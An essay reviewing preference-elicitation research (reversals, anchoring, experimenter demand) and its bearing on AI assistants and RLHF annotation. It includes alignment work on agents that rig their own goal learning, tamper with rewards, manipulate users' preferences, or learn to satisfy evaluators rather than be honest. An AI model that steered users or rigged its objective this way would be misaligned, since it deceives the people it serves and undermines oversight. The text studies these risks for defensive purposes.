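| Bet | Sure sum she finds just as good | Best price for her to state under BDM |
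|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of $4 | $3.24 | $3.59 |
| 50% chance of $10 | $2.50 | $3.82 |

She chooses the 90 per cent bet over the other one, but when asked to price them, she does best to put the higher price on the other bet. Her preferences are stable and she has made no mistake. She cares a great deal about certainty, but nothing in the pricing procedure is certain, so a bet compares less badly with cash there than it would with a guaranteed sum.

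This argument preserves stable preferences but makes the procedure a less reliable way to reveal them. A questioner would have to know how someone treats risk before trusting her price for anything uncertain, and most goals that people discuss with an AI assistant are uncertain. The argument also cannot explain all the evidence. The 173 students in the first experiment faced no random price. They only had to imagine a sum that they would find as good as the bet, yet they reversed at least as often as the students who used BDM. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also report reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, including for bets that lose money on average.

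### Arbitrary numbers and orderly answers

A preference reversal requires two kinds of question, but Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, asked whether a meaningless number could change the answers to just one kind. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student first decided whether to buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of her social security number, and then stated the most she would pay. Under BDM she might really have to buy, so she had a reason to answer accurately.

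Students whose digits fell in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. For every product, students with above-median digits offered at least 57 per cent more than the others. Yet over 95 per cent of students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for an ordinary one.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would consider anything from $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for the better one, and her digits are 25. Those ranges don't determine whether she should pay $25 for the ordinary bottle. If she happens to say yes, she sets a precedent. The better wine must now be worth more than $25 to her, and her later prices will fit together as if they came from a settled preference.

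The next experiment used an annoying noise that students could sample before pricing it, to rule out ignorance of the product. Students who had considered hearing it again for 50 cents later asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40. The gap did not close over nine rounds of BDM, even though students consistently asked for more money when the noise lasted longer. In another experiment, the noises were ten times as long and the sums ten times as large, and social security digits still affected the prices. When students saw three suggested prices in a row, the first had more influence than the most recent.

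An auction did not remove the effect of the starting numbers. Bids converged within each group, but groups with different starting numbers stayed apart, much as in Tufano's markets for the vinegar drink. This affects how to interpret the evidence that markets eliminate preference reversals. Collins and James (2015) note that Cox and Grether (1996) reduced the reversal rate, but Ariely and colleagues point out that their bidders also adjusted their bids to the market price. The bidders' answers may have become more consistent because they all had the same cue.

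The noise experiments also show a limit to the arbitrariness. Students ranked the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, and the suggested price did not affect where they put it. They seem to have had a fairly stable idea of how unpleasant the noise was, but very little idea of how many cents that was worth. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, a later paper by the same three researchers, reports cases in which people who had sampled an experience did not know whether it was good or bad.

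Other researchers have since found smaller effects. An anchor is a number that pulls a later answer towards it. In *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) describe results that are robust for classic anchoring tasks but inconsistent when the answer expresses a preference. Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combined 2,601 measured effects. The overall effect was about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large, and it stayed large after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But it shrank or vanished when the anchor was a random number and when people had incentives to answer well. The social security experiment had both features, so its threefold difference in price is probably far from typical.

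Incentives do not reliably remove the effect, however. *Anchoring in Payment* reports sixteen field studies in which almost 22,000 people could pay what they wanted for a product. Anchors influenced real payments as well as hypothetical ones. A random number is also an unusually weak anchor, because people can see that it has nothing to do with the product. If an AI assistant asks whether £200 would be too much for a hotel room, the user will reasonably assume that rooms cost about that much.

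### Annotators who disagree with themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues apply the theory to the ratings that developers use in RLHF. They divide annotators' responses into four types, each of which calls for different treatment:

| Type | What the annotator does | Example of two ratings of one reply | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having a preference | Correct facts about geocaching: 89 and 15 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
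| Constructed preference | Judges by whatever stands out at the time | A suggestion to stop discussing slavery: 90 and 59 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Misreads the reply or the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | Expresses a real view, perhaps an unsettled one | Agreement with a political statement: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

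They examined 44 repeated ratings from PRISM and classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as genuine. The classification depends heavily on their sense of what a person could plausibly care about. For example, they classed all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes.

Their tests for telling the types apart are more objective. A developer can repeat, reword and reorder questions, and can also compare an annotator's answers to different items about the same value. Ghafouri and colleagues found gaps of at least 15 points in 20 per cent of 683 pairs of similar items in PRISM, and in 36 per cent of 673 pairs in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were.

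Some of the PluriHarms pairs differed in meaning, so different ratings could be reasonable. Even for the three pairs the researchers judged equivalent, 17 per cent of the ratings were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. A nuclear engineer would see the same danger in both, but someone who knows little about reactors might read the second as a question about efficiency. If the annotator read it that way, they misunderstood the prompt and may have firm views about sabotage.

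Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators who were more consistent than the median rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. When the researchers removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. This is a serious warning for developers who rely on large numbers of ratings, because averaging cannot cancel errors that mostly point in one direction.

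It does not show that the remaining annotators were right. A person who gives almost every prompt a score near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the test may somewhat favour severe raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models.

The work of Ariely and colleagues also implies that a person can pass a consistency test by remembering her first answer and repeating it, even if an arbitrary number produced that answer. The tests also miss differences in interpretation. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can be consistent while answering different questions. To detect this, developers would have to ask annotators what they understood by the word.

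### Whether an unstable answer is still worth having

A defender of current practice can reply that unstable answers carry information. Someone who chooses reply A over reply B three times out of four has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry formula turns into a modest score gap of 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such answers is often defensible, but they worry that different causes can produce the same 75 per cent rate.

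Two users might each choose the cheaper of two travel plans three times out of four. The first is torn between cost and speed and leans slightly towards cost. The second picks the cheaper plan only when its description mentions savings, as three of the four descriptions did. The 75 per cent figure reasonably summarises what the first user wants, but for the second it mostly reflects how the assistant wrote its descriptions, and it would fall to 25 per cent if only one description in four mentioned savings. A more complex statistical model could distinguish the two users, but only if the developer had varied the wording and kept a record of it.

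In the experiments, people were consistent when one option was obviously better, such as a shorter noise or a better wine. They were much less consistent when they had to trade one attribute against another, such as the odds of a bet against its prize, or convert a feeling into a number. The objection therefore holds for many ordinary comparisons, and pairwise choices are probably more reliable than ratings out of 100. It is weaker for difficult trade-offs, such as caution against helpfulness, where developers most need to know what people think. Confidence does not guarantee a stable preference in these cases, since the students who reversed their preferences were as sure of their choices as the others.

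### A building code for questions

If people construct their answers, a questioner can at least help them do it well. Payne, Bettman and David Schkade proposed in 1999 that researchers adopt a "building code" for preference questions. They compared asking about preferences to architecture, which builds something, rather than to archaeology, which uncovers what is already there. Their code covers common faults in how people construct preferences, such as considering too few options, avoiding painful trade-offs and giving too much weight to whatever is most prominent. A good questioner would draw attention to the respondent's several objectives, make the trade-offs explicit and ask for the answer in more than one form.

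The assistant from the flight example could easily follow such a code. It would show the user both fares and both journey times instead of asking whether she wants a "cheap" flight or a "short" one. It would ask her to choose and, separately, how much she would pay to save six hours. If she chose the £90 ticket but said she would pay £150 to save the time, the assistant would point out that the shorter flight costs only £120 more and let her reconsider. Asking for her reasons would be a weaker check, because people in choice-blindness experiments readily justify choices they never made.

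This takes time, and few users want an interview before every booking. Developers who collect ratings face the same problem on a larger scale. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that developers repeat or reword only a small subset of items, which would show roughly how far to trust the other ratings.

An easier measure is to offer a "no opinion" option. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding "I don't know" changed the distribution of answers dramatically, which suggests that many people answer only because the form requires it. However, people who do have a view can choose the option to finish sooner, and they would have a reason to if the developer paid them by the item. Still, an assistant that has stored "no preference between cheap and short" rather than "cheap" has a reason to ask again before an expensive trip.

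The code also leaves more to the questioner, who must choose which objectives to mention, which trade-offs to make explicit and when the respondent has thought for long enough. A researcher with no stake in the answer can make those choices in good faith, but an assistant that earns a commission on the cheaper ticket could follow every step of the code and still lead the user to that ticket.

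## The view that the questioner's objective must be fixed

Some AI researchers would remove an assistant's reason to steer its users, so that nobody has to check every question for slanted wording. If that reason is a commission on cheap tickets, for example, it is easy to spot and remove.

A system that learns its goal from people while pursuing that goal can have a less obvious incentive. If it scores well by achieving whatever goal it ends up with, it gains by ending up with an easy one. Developers can reduce this risk by having the system learn the goal before pursuing it, as Ouyang and colleagues did when they fitted a reward model before training against it. An assistant that keeps learning about a user while it works for her doesn't separate these stages.

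### Learning a goal while pursuing it

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses an agent that takes a fixed number of actions and receives an observation after each one. The complete sequence of actions and observations is a history, h. A policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A reward function, R, gives every history a score and so represents a possible goal. For each history, a learning process gives the probability P(R | h) that R is the goal to pursue.

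The definition is very broad. It covers an agent that asks its user a question, and also one that writes down a goal for itself and then reads it. In either case, the agent's expected score under a policy is

V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R(h).

The history h affects both the score, R(h), and the probability of each goal, P(R | h). An agent can therefore raise V by doing better at a goal or by changing how probable each goal is.

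In the researchers' main example, the agent is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and treats the first answer as final. Suppose the agent knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Banking is easier to succeed at, so the banker goal is worth 10 and the doctor goal is worth 1. The agent therefore asks the mother. It learns nothing, because it could already predict both answers, and it has in effect picked its own career.

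A different rule for settling the goal removes the gain:

| Rule | Score if the agent asks the mother | Score if it asks the father |
|---|---|---|
| The first parent asked decides | 10 | 1 |
| The father decides, whomever the agent asks | 1 | 1 |
| A fair coin picks the parent who decides | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Settling in advance that the agent will ask the father, or letting a coin it cannot bias decide, prevents the agent from choosing the child's career by choosing whom to ask. Neither rule guarantees that the child ends up in the right career.

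### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that a learning process should meet. A process is unriggable if the expected goal does not depend on the agent's policy. Write e(h) for the average of the candidate goals after history h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if

Σₕ P(h | π) e(h)

is the same for every policy π, both at the start and after any partial history.

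A process is uninfluenceable if it only learns facts about the environment. Some rule must link each possible environment, μ, to the right goal, and the agent's experience must matter only as evidence about which environment it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

If the first answer is final, the agent's beliefs about the parents determine which condition holds:

| What the agent believes | Type of process | Reason |
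|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but it doesn't know on which career | Uninfluenceable | Either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | The choice of parent can change the goal, but the agent can't predict how |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | The agent picks the goal by picking the parent |

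Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. An agent that expected new evidence to move its beliefs in a particular direction should have moved them already, so its average belief after seeing the evidence must equal its belief beforehand. Its actions affect which evidence it gets but not this average.

The theorem also has a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected goal after every history, so the same policies are best under both.

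The example of the parents who answer independently shows why. The agent starts with an even mixture of the banker goal B and the doctor goal D, ½B + ½D. Hearing "banker" from either parent adds ½B − ½D, which gives B, and hearing "doctor" subtracts the same amount, which gives D. We can then assign each environment a goal by adding to this mixture the changes from both parents' answers, including the answer of the parent the agent never asks. If both would say "banker", the goal is 1½B − ½D. If they would disagree, the changes cancel and the goal remains ½B + ½D.

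An agent that hears "banker" from the mother could be in either of those environments, and their goals average to B. The father's unheard answer makes no difference on average, because in an unriggable process the changes that follow any action average to zero. But the resulting goals can be odd. For example, the goal 1½B − ½D penalises success as a doctor, which neither parent asked for.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong if the agent can change which goal each outcome gives it. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that it will want black to win if it plays white, and white to win if it plays black. Each goal still has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, so the process is unriggable. But an agent that makes this swap only has to lose the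 game, which is much easier than winning.

### Worse under every goal

A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every goal it is considering. Suppose that asking the mother costs one point whichever career is right:

| Action | Score under the banker goal | Score under the doctor goal | Goal that results | Score the agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
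| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father scores one point higher than asking the mother under either goal. The agent asks the mother anyway, because it compares the 9 points it would get from asking her, scored under one goal, with the 1 point it would get from asking the father, scored under the other. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice. For any riggable process, the best policy would make such a sacrifice if the candidate goals assigned certain scores.

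They also trained simple agents on a small grid containing both parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope. Reaching the money earned 10 points under the banker goal, reaching the stethoscope earned 1 under the doctor goal, and each step subtracted 0.1. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent asked neither. Its goal remained an even mixture of the two until it asked, so it went straight for the money, scoring 4.9 under that mixture but −0.1 under the doctor goal. When the parents were certain to disagree, the agent took four extra steps to ask the mother, whose answer it could already predict.

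An AI assistant could fail in the same way by not asking. If it expects the user to rule out an easy plan, it may score better by going ahead without checking, and inspecting the questions it does ask would not reveal this.

Naming the father in advance also leaves the agent free to lobby him before he answers. Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to use a hypothetical answer. Suppose someone will write the agent's goal on a note in an hour's time. If the agent must pursue whatever goal is on the note, it can write the note itself. It gains nothing from a forgery if it must instead pursue the goal that would have been on the note had nobody switched it on. More generally, the designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by choosing a default policy and having the agent pursue the goal that would have resulted from that policy. A travel assistant, for example, could work towards the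 answer a user would have given after seeing a plain table of fares and journey times.

This does not remove every reason to influence people. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that such an agent still gains from better information, and might forcefully interrogate a user to get it. The agent might also ignore a real correction because the user would not have made it under the default policy. Influence that serves learning can be harmless, though. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes robots that steer people into situations where the people's actions reveal more about their goals.

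### A goal that only the human knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a model that researchers now often call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter, θ, that represents what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, but both know the prior probability of each value. In this model, a robot that watches someone make coffee should learn to bring her coffee rather than to want coffee for itself.

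The robot's objective is to maximise the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The reward parameter θ stays fixed throughout the game, so changing the human's answer cannot change what the robot should do and only gives the robot worse evidence about θ.

The shared reward also gives the human a reason to be informative, without the random price that BDM requires. Suppose a woman values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. The robot assumes she makes whatever she likes best, and it starts with every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. If she makes two staples, it estimates she values a staple at 0.75 and makes 90 of them.

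| She makes | Value of her items | The robot makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She does best to make one of each, even though she would slightly prefer two staples, because this choice gives the robot more accurate information about what to do next. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach in this way rather than simply demonstrate what they like.

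To interpret her choice, the robot needs the initial probabilities of her possible goals and a model of how she chooses. Later work makes similar assumptions. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), both players know the initial probabilities, and the robot's belief about the goal depends on the human's policy. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) allows people to differ in how rational they are, but assumes that both players know the parameters of the game. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier models of human error also assume that the way a person chooses stays the same over time. That is a poor description of someone who is still learning what she likes, even if her underlying preferences don't change.

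The model is also harder to apply when a robot serves several people with different goals. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) notes that the impossibility theorems of voting theory then apply, so people may again gain by misleading the robot. In the game it studies, people first choose options for themselves while the robot learns from their choices. Anyone who picks a worse option to mislead the robot also receives that option, which gives people some reason to be honest.

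### Leaving one effect out of the score

Sometimes nobody can specify what a good outcome would be. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of an environment delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately. Examples include political beliefs and users' tastes. They cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a recommendation system can do well by making its users more predictable instead of catering to their tastes.

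The wording of a question can affect an assistant's reward in two ways, by making the options clearer and by changing what the user prefers. A path-specific objective counts the effect of clarity and leaves out the effect of changed preferences. Let a be the agent's action, ā a default action, and Z the delicate state, here the user's preferences. In the simplest case, the developer replaces the ordinary reward R(a, Z after a) with

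R(a, Z after ā).

The agent still chooses its action, but the developer scores it as if the user's preferences had developed under the default.

Suppose the assistant earns £10 for each cheap ticket. With a plain question, 40 users in every 100 prefer the cheap flight, and with a slanted question 70 do. Under an ordinary objective, the plain question is worth £400 per 100 users and the slanted one £700. Under a path-specific objective with the plain question as its default, both are worth £400, so the assistant gains nothing by slanting the question.

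Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulated recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article. They tried three ways of setting the default: simulating what would have happened under random recommendations, assuming a simple rule for how tastes drift, and freezing tastes at their starting point. All three reduced the change in users' tastes without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to the training time.

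Users' tastes still changed somewhat, because users in the simulation grew more interested in whatever they saw, even when the recommendations were random. The method therefore also requires the delicate state to be stable, meaning that an agent with no incentive to change it is unlikely to do harm by accident. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since they already withstand influence from many directions. Answers to preference queries often look less stable. In Ariely and colleagues' experiment, social security digits changed what students offered to pay for keyboards, even though nobody had chosen the digits for that purpose.

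A developer who uses this method must be able to observe the user's preferences at least partly and have a causal model of how those preferences would have developed under the default. The developer must also decide which parts of a person's mind to treat as delicate, which is an ethical choice.

### Telling preferences from mistakes

A system that learns from answers needs a way to separate what people want from the mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that observation alone cannot provide one. They treat a person's behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

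Take the user who tells the assistant that she wants a "cheap" flight. At least three explanations fit:

- She wants a cheap flight and says so.
- She wants a short flight, but always says the opposite of what she wants.
- She has no preference and says "cheap" automatically.

More data would not show which of the three explanations is right, because all three fit everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the assistant can predict her behaviour perfectly.

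The second and third explanations can't be rejected as needlessly complicated. Reversing both her goal and her planner adds almost nothing to the length of a computer program that describes them, so a goal and its exact opposite are about equally simple. Treating all her behaviour as automatic is close to the simplest explanation possible, because it requires only a description of what she does. A realistic explanation probably has to be longer, since it must also specify her mistakes. For the social security experiment, that would include how strongly the digits affected each person's price for each product.

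A designer must therefore add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. They don't think this makes the problem hopeless, since people often agree about what others want and so must share some assumptions of this kind. But the result means that an uninfluenceable process isn't guaranteed to learn the right goals. If the assistant assumed that users always say the opposite of what they want, it could learn without any manipulation and still get every goal backwards.

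*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls the inference of rewards from behaviour ill-posed, because many reward functions can produce the same actions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where researchers already know the reward. Drichoutis and colleagues used a task of this kind when they asked people to price a card with a fixed cash value. Such tasks can show how a person errs about money, but may reveal little about how she errs when choosing a career.

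### Choosing the default

Hypothetical answers and path-specific objectives both require someone to decide what an uninfluenced answer would be. If people have settled preferences, as Plott believes, this decision may not matter much, because any reasonable default question should produce a similar answer. If they form preferences while answering, the default question helps determine their answer. In the disease problem, an agent could not influence the goal once the designer had fixed the wording, but the designer's wording would determine which programme most people picked.

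A fixed default is still an improvement in some respects, because other people can inspect it and argue about it, while an agent could use a different slant for every user and choose whichever raised its own score. But choosing the default is a decision about how to ask, and the "building code" for preference questions offers more guidance on that than the mathematics does.

### Getting the objective into the system

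Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast robots with the employees whom economists study. Employees have their own desires, whereas a robot would lack only information, because a designer who knew the right reward function could program it in. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, draw a related contrast with mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules such as those of auctions. Mechanism design takes each participant's aims as given and makes honesty serve those aims in a particular situation. Training shapes the aims themselves, so developers can try to produce a system that is honest even when it gains nothing from honesty.

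This is the main attraction of fixing the objective, but developers cannot be sure that training has worked. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. A system that reports its beliefs and one that reports what it predicts its evaluators will accept can behave identically as long as the evaluators make no mistakes. They may behave differently once the evaluators can no longer tell what is true.

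The main theorem concerns answers about facts, but it follows from a more general result about any two goals that favour the same behaviour in training. For example, a system trained to ask neutral questions might instead learn to ask questions that inspectors consider neutral. The theorem implies that developers can't be certain a system has learned the intended goal, but training may still succeed, and examining the system's internal workings as well as its behaviour may help.

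Even a successful design could be inconvenient to use. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. To make a process strictly unriggable, designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking someone a question. Users would then lose much of their ability to correct the process when it turned out to be wrong. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to change. A developer who accepted that compromise would give the agent some influence and would need a way to measure it.

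## The view that influence can be measured and bounded

Anyone who asks a question has to choose what to include and what to put first. Even a plain table of fares and journey times has a top row, and someone decided whether to include a column for legroom. Even if no preference query is free of influence, a questioner can vary the influence on purpose, measure how much the answers change, and act only on conclusions that hold at both ends of the range. A developer can do this without knowing whether people have settled preferences or what objective the AI asking the questions has learned.

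### Telling people what the experimenter wants

Economists developed one version of this method to deal with their own influence on the people they study. Participants often guess what result the researcher hopes for and try to supply it, a problem known as a demand effect. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) imagine a man who has $10 to share with a stranger and would naturally give $4. If he hears that the stranger knows about the choice, he guesses that the researcher wants generosity and gives $5. If he hears that the stranger doesn't know, he guesses that the researcher wants selfishness and gives nothing. The researcher would conclude that the stranger's knowledge raises giving by $5, even though it doesn't change what the man prefers.

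Researchers usually try to hide what they hope to find, but in an investment task, De Quidt and colleagues told some participants that the researchers expected people to invest more than they normally would, and told others that the researchers expected people to invest less. If these hints are stronger than any that participants would have picked up by themselves, the average investment without any hints must lie between the two groups' averages.

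The team ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people. The 11 tasks included sharing money with a stranger, choosing between earlier and later payments, and pressing two keys in turn for ten minutes. The table gives the gap between the groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers to the same task vary.

| Hint | What participants read | Average gap | Range across tasks |
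|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | The researchers expect people to do more (or less) than they normally would | 0.13 | About 0 to 0.29 |
| Strong | Doing more (or less) than normal would be a favour to the researchers | 0.6 | 0.23 to 1.06 |

Hints can also bound the difference between two conditions. The researchers found the smallest effect that pay might have on key-pressing by comparing paid participants who received the low hint with unpaid participants who received the high one. They found the largest by reversing the hints. The range was 0.67 to 0.75 standard deviations with weak hints and 0.23 to 1.21 with strong ones. Pay increased effort in either case, although the strong hints leave the size of the increase very uncertain.

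Whether the bounds hold depends on how participants weigh the announcement against what they have already guessed. In the team's model, a participant's belief runs from −1 (the researcher certainly wants a low answer) to +1 (certainly a high one). Suppose the design of the experiment has already hinted at a high answer, with reliability q, and the participant then reads an announcement that favours a low one, with reliability p. The belief becomes

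(q − p) / (1 − qp).

With q = 0.3 and p = 0.5, the participant's belief is about −0.24. The participant now leans low, so the answer falls below its natural level and works as a lower bound. With q = 0.7, the belief stays positive, at about +0.31, so the supposed lower bound is above the natural answer. The announcement must therefore be at least as informative as any hint already present. Participants must also believe it, so the method fails with people who expect researchers to mislead them.

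Nobody can check this condition directly, because the natural answer is unknown. The team compared their hints with five earlier studies that changed who could observe people sharing money. Those changes reduced giving by about 21 per cent on average, though some of that may reflect a real change in what people wanted to do. The weak hints made a difference of 17 per cent and the strong hints 42 per cent, so the weak bounds may be slightly too narrow for some experiments.

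The method also fails if too many people do the opposite of what the researchers ask. When participants did a task twice, with a strong hint only the second time, about 65 per cent moved in the requested direction, 30 per cent did not move and 5 per cent moved the other way. People who made real choices for money generally responded to hints as much as people who made hypothetical ones, except in the key-pressing task, where unpaid people responded to strong hints about three and a half times as strongly as paid people did. A small reward for honest answers may therefore not stop respondents from trying to please the questioner.

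Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tested whether an ill-intentioned researcher could overturn well-known results with strong hints. They gave opposite hints to the two groups they were comparing, chosen to distort the comparison as much as possible. For example, a food bank received $7.65 more per person when the researchers matched each donation, and still received $6.20 more when the hints worked against this result. None of the three established effects they tested disappeared or reversed, either among 236 students or in online samples of 756 and 732 people. In the online samples, however, the hints produced an effect in a test of impatience where there should have been none.

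*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that good design is normally sufficient and that demand effects have limited potential impact. This is reassuring about experiments, but it may not extend to AI assistants, because the hints in these two studies were a single added sentence and an assistant can talk to someone for an hour.

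### Choices that never reverse

Bounds on an average do not tell an assistant what to do for one person whose answers conflict. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose respecting a person's choices where they agree and accepting the ambiguity where they don't. Option x counts as better than option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any admissible frame. In symbols,

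x P* y if y ∉ C(X, d) for every admissible pair (X, d) in which X contains both x and y,

where X is a set of options, d is a frame, and C(X, d) is what the person is willing to choose from X under d.

The rule does not rank the £90 ticket against the £210 one for the user who says "cheap" when the assistant offers to save her £120 and "short" when it offers to save her six hours. But if a third ticket costs £230 and takes five hours, and she never chooses it over the faster £210 ticket however the assistant words the question, the assistant can safely leave it out.

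Bernheim and Rangel also apply the rule to anchors of the kind that Ariely and colleagues used. If a student would pay $16 for a keyboard after seeing one number and $56 after seeing another, the keyboard is better for her than any sum below $16 and worse than any sum above $56. The rule doesn't rank the keyboard against sums between those figures.

The verdicts the rule does give never form a circle. Suppose A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A. Someone choosing from all three could not pick A when C is available, B when A is available, or C when B is available, yet she has to pick something. An assistant that followed the rule would therefore avoid the trap in which Lichtenstein and Slovic's student could have lost 150 points.

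Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other rule either ranks fewer options or sometimes overrules a choice the person made under an admissible frame. They also show that when a person's inconsistencies are small, the rule gives almost the same results as standard economics, which treats every choice as showing what the person prefers. The extra caution loses very few verdicts if experience makes people as consistent as Plott expects, but it can lose many if it doesn't, because each additional frame can only remove verdicts.

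### What two frames reveal about a group

To use this rule, an analyst has to know what the same person would choose under different frames, but most datasets record only one answer per person. Goldin and Reck (2018) show in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* how much an analyst can still learn about a group. Suppose a developer randomly assigns users to one of two wordings, one favouring option A, a cheap flight, and the other favouring option B, a short flight. Under the first wording, 70 per cent choose A, and under the second, 40 per cent do.

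Goldin and Reck's main assumption, frame monotonicity, is that the frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction. Under this assumption, anyone who chooses against the frame is unaffected by it. The 40 per cent who choose A despite the wording that favours B would therefore choose A under either wording, and the 30 per cent who choose B despite the wording that favours A would choose B under either wording.

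| Users | Share | Do they prefer A? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A under both wordings | 40% | Yes |
| Choose B under both wordings | 30% | No |
| Follow the wording | 30% | Unknown |

Support for A is therefore between 40 per cent (if everyone who follows the wording prefers B) and 70 per cent (if they all prefer A).

A single figure requires a further assumption, that people's sensitivity to the frame is unrelated to what they prefer. The consistent users then represent everyone, and support for A is

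0.40 / (0.40 + 0.30) ≈ 57 per cent.

Goldin and Reck warn that this assumption will often fail because, for example, people may think harder when they have more to lose. If users who prefer cheap flights have tight budgets, while those who prefer short flights hardly mind, the consistent group will contain too many people who prefer cheap flights, and 57 per cent will be too high. Sensitivity to the frame was clearly related to preferences in their own data on a company pension plan, where employees whose choices depended on whether enrolment was automatic were more likely to want to enrol.

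A developer who knows something about the users can make the assumption separately for each type. Suppose half of them travel for leisure and half for business:

| Users | Choose A, wording favours A | Choose A, wording favours B | Estimated support for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leisure | 80% | 70% | 70/90 ≈ 78% |
| Business | 60% | 10% | 10/50 = 20% |
| All | 70% | 40% | 49% (average of the two) |

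The overall choices are the same as before, but the estimate falls from 57 to 49 per cent, and A loses its majority. Leisure travellers make up 64 per cent of the consistent users, so the simpler calculation gave them too much weight.

If some users react against the wording, the bounds widen. Support for A could be from 35 to 75 per cent if 5 per cent of users do so, and from 10 to 100 per cent if there is no limit on their number. The method also treats consistent answers as true preferences. If both wordings put the price in large type and the journey time in small type, comparing the answers will not reveal the bias they share.

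Randomising the wording and averaging the answers does not remove the wording's influence, because users who follow the wording split evenly between the options and pull the average towards 50 per cent. In the disease problem, average support for the certain programme was 47 per cent, but Goldin and Reck's method gives a range of 22 to 72 per cent, which more accurately reflects how little we can learn from the answers.

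### A procedure for an AI questioner

None of these economists designed their methods for an AI system that asks people what they want. Extending them to one is speculative, but a developer could combine them in four steps:

1. The developer approves several wordings, with at least one slanted each way, and a random draw that the assistant cannot influence picks one for each user.
2. A second system, which gains nothing from any particular answer, puts the same questions to a random sample of users.
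3. The assistant repeats some questions, sometimes in the same words and sometimes in different ones.
4. The assistant acts on the answers only if it would do the same thing at both ends of the range.

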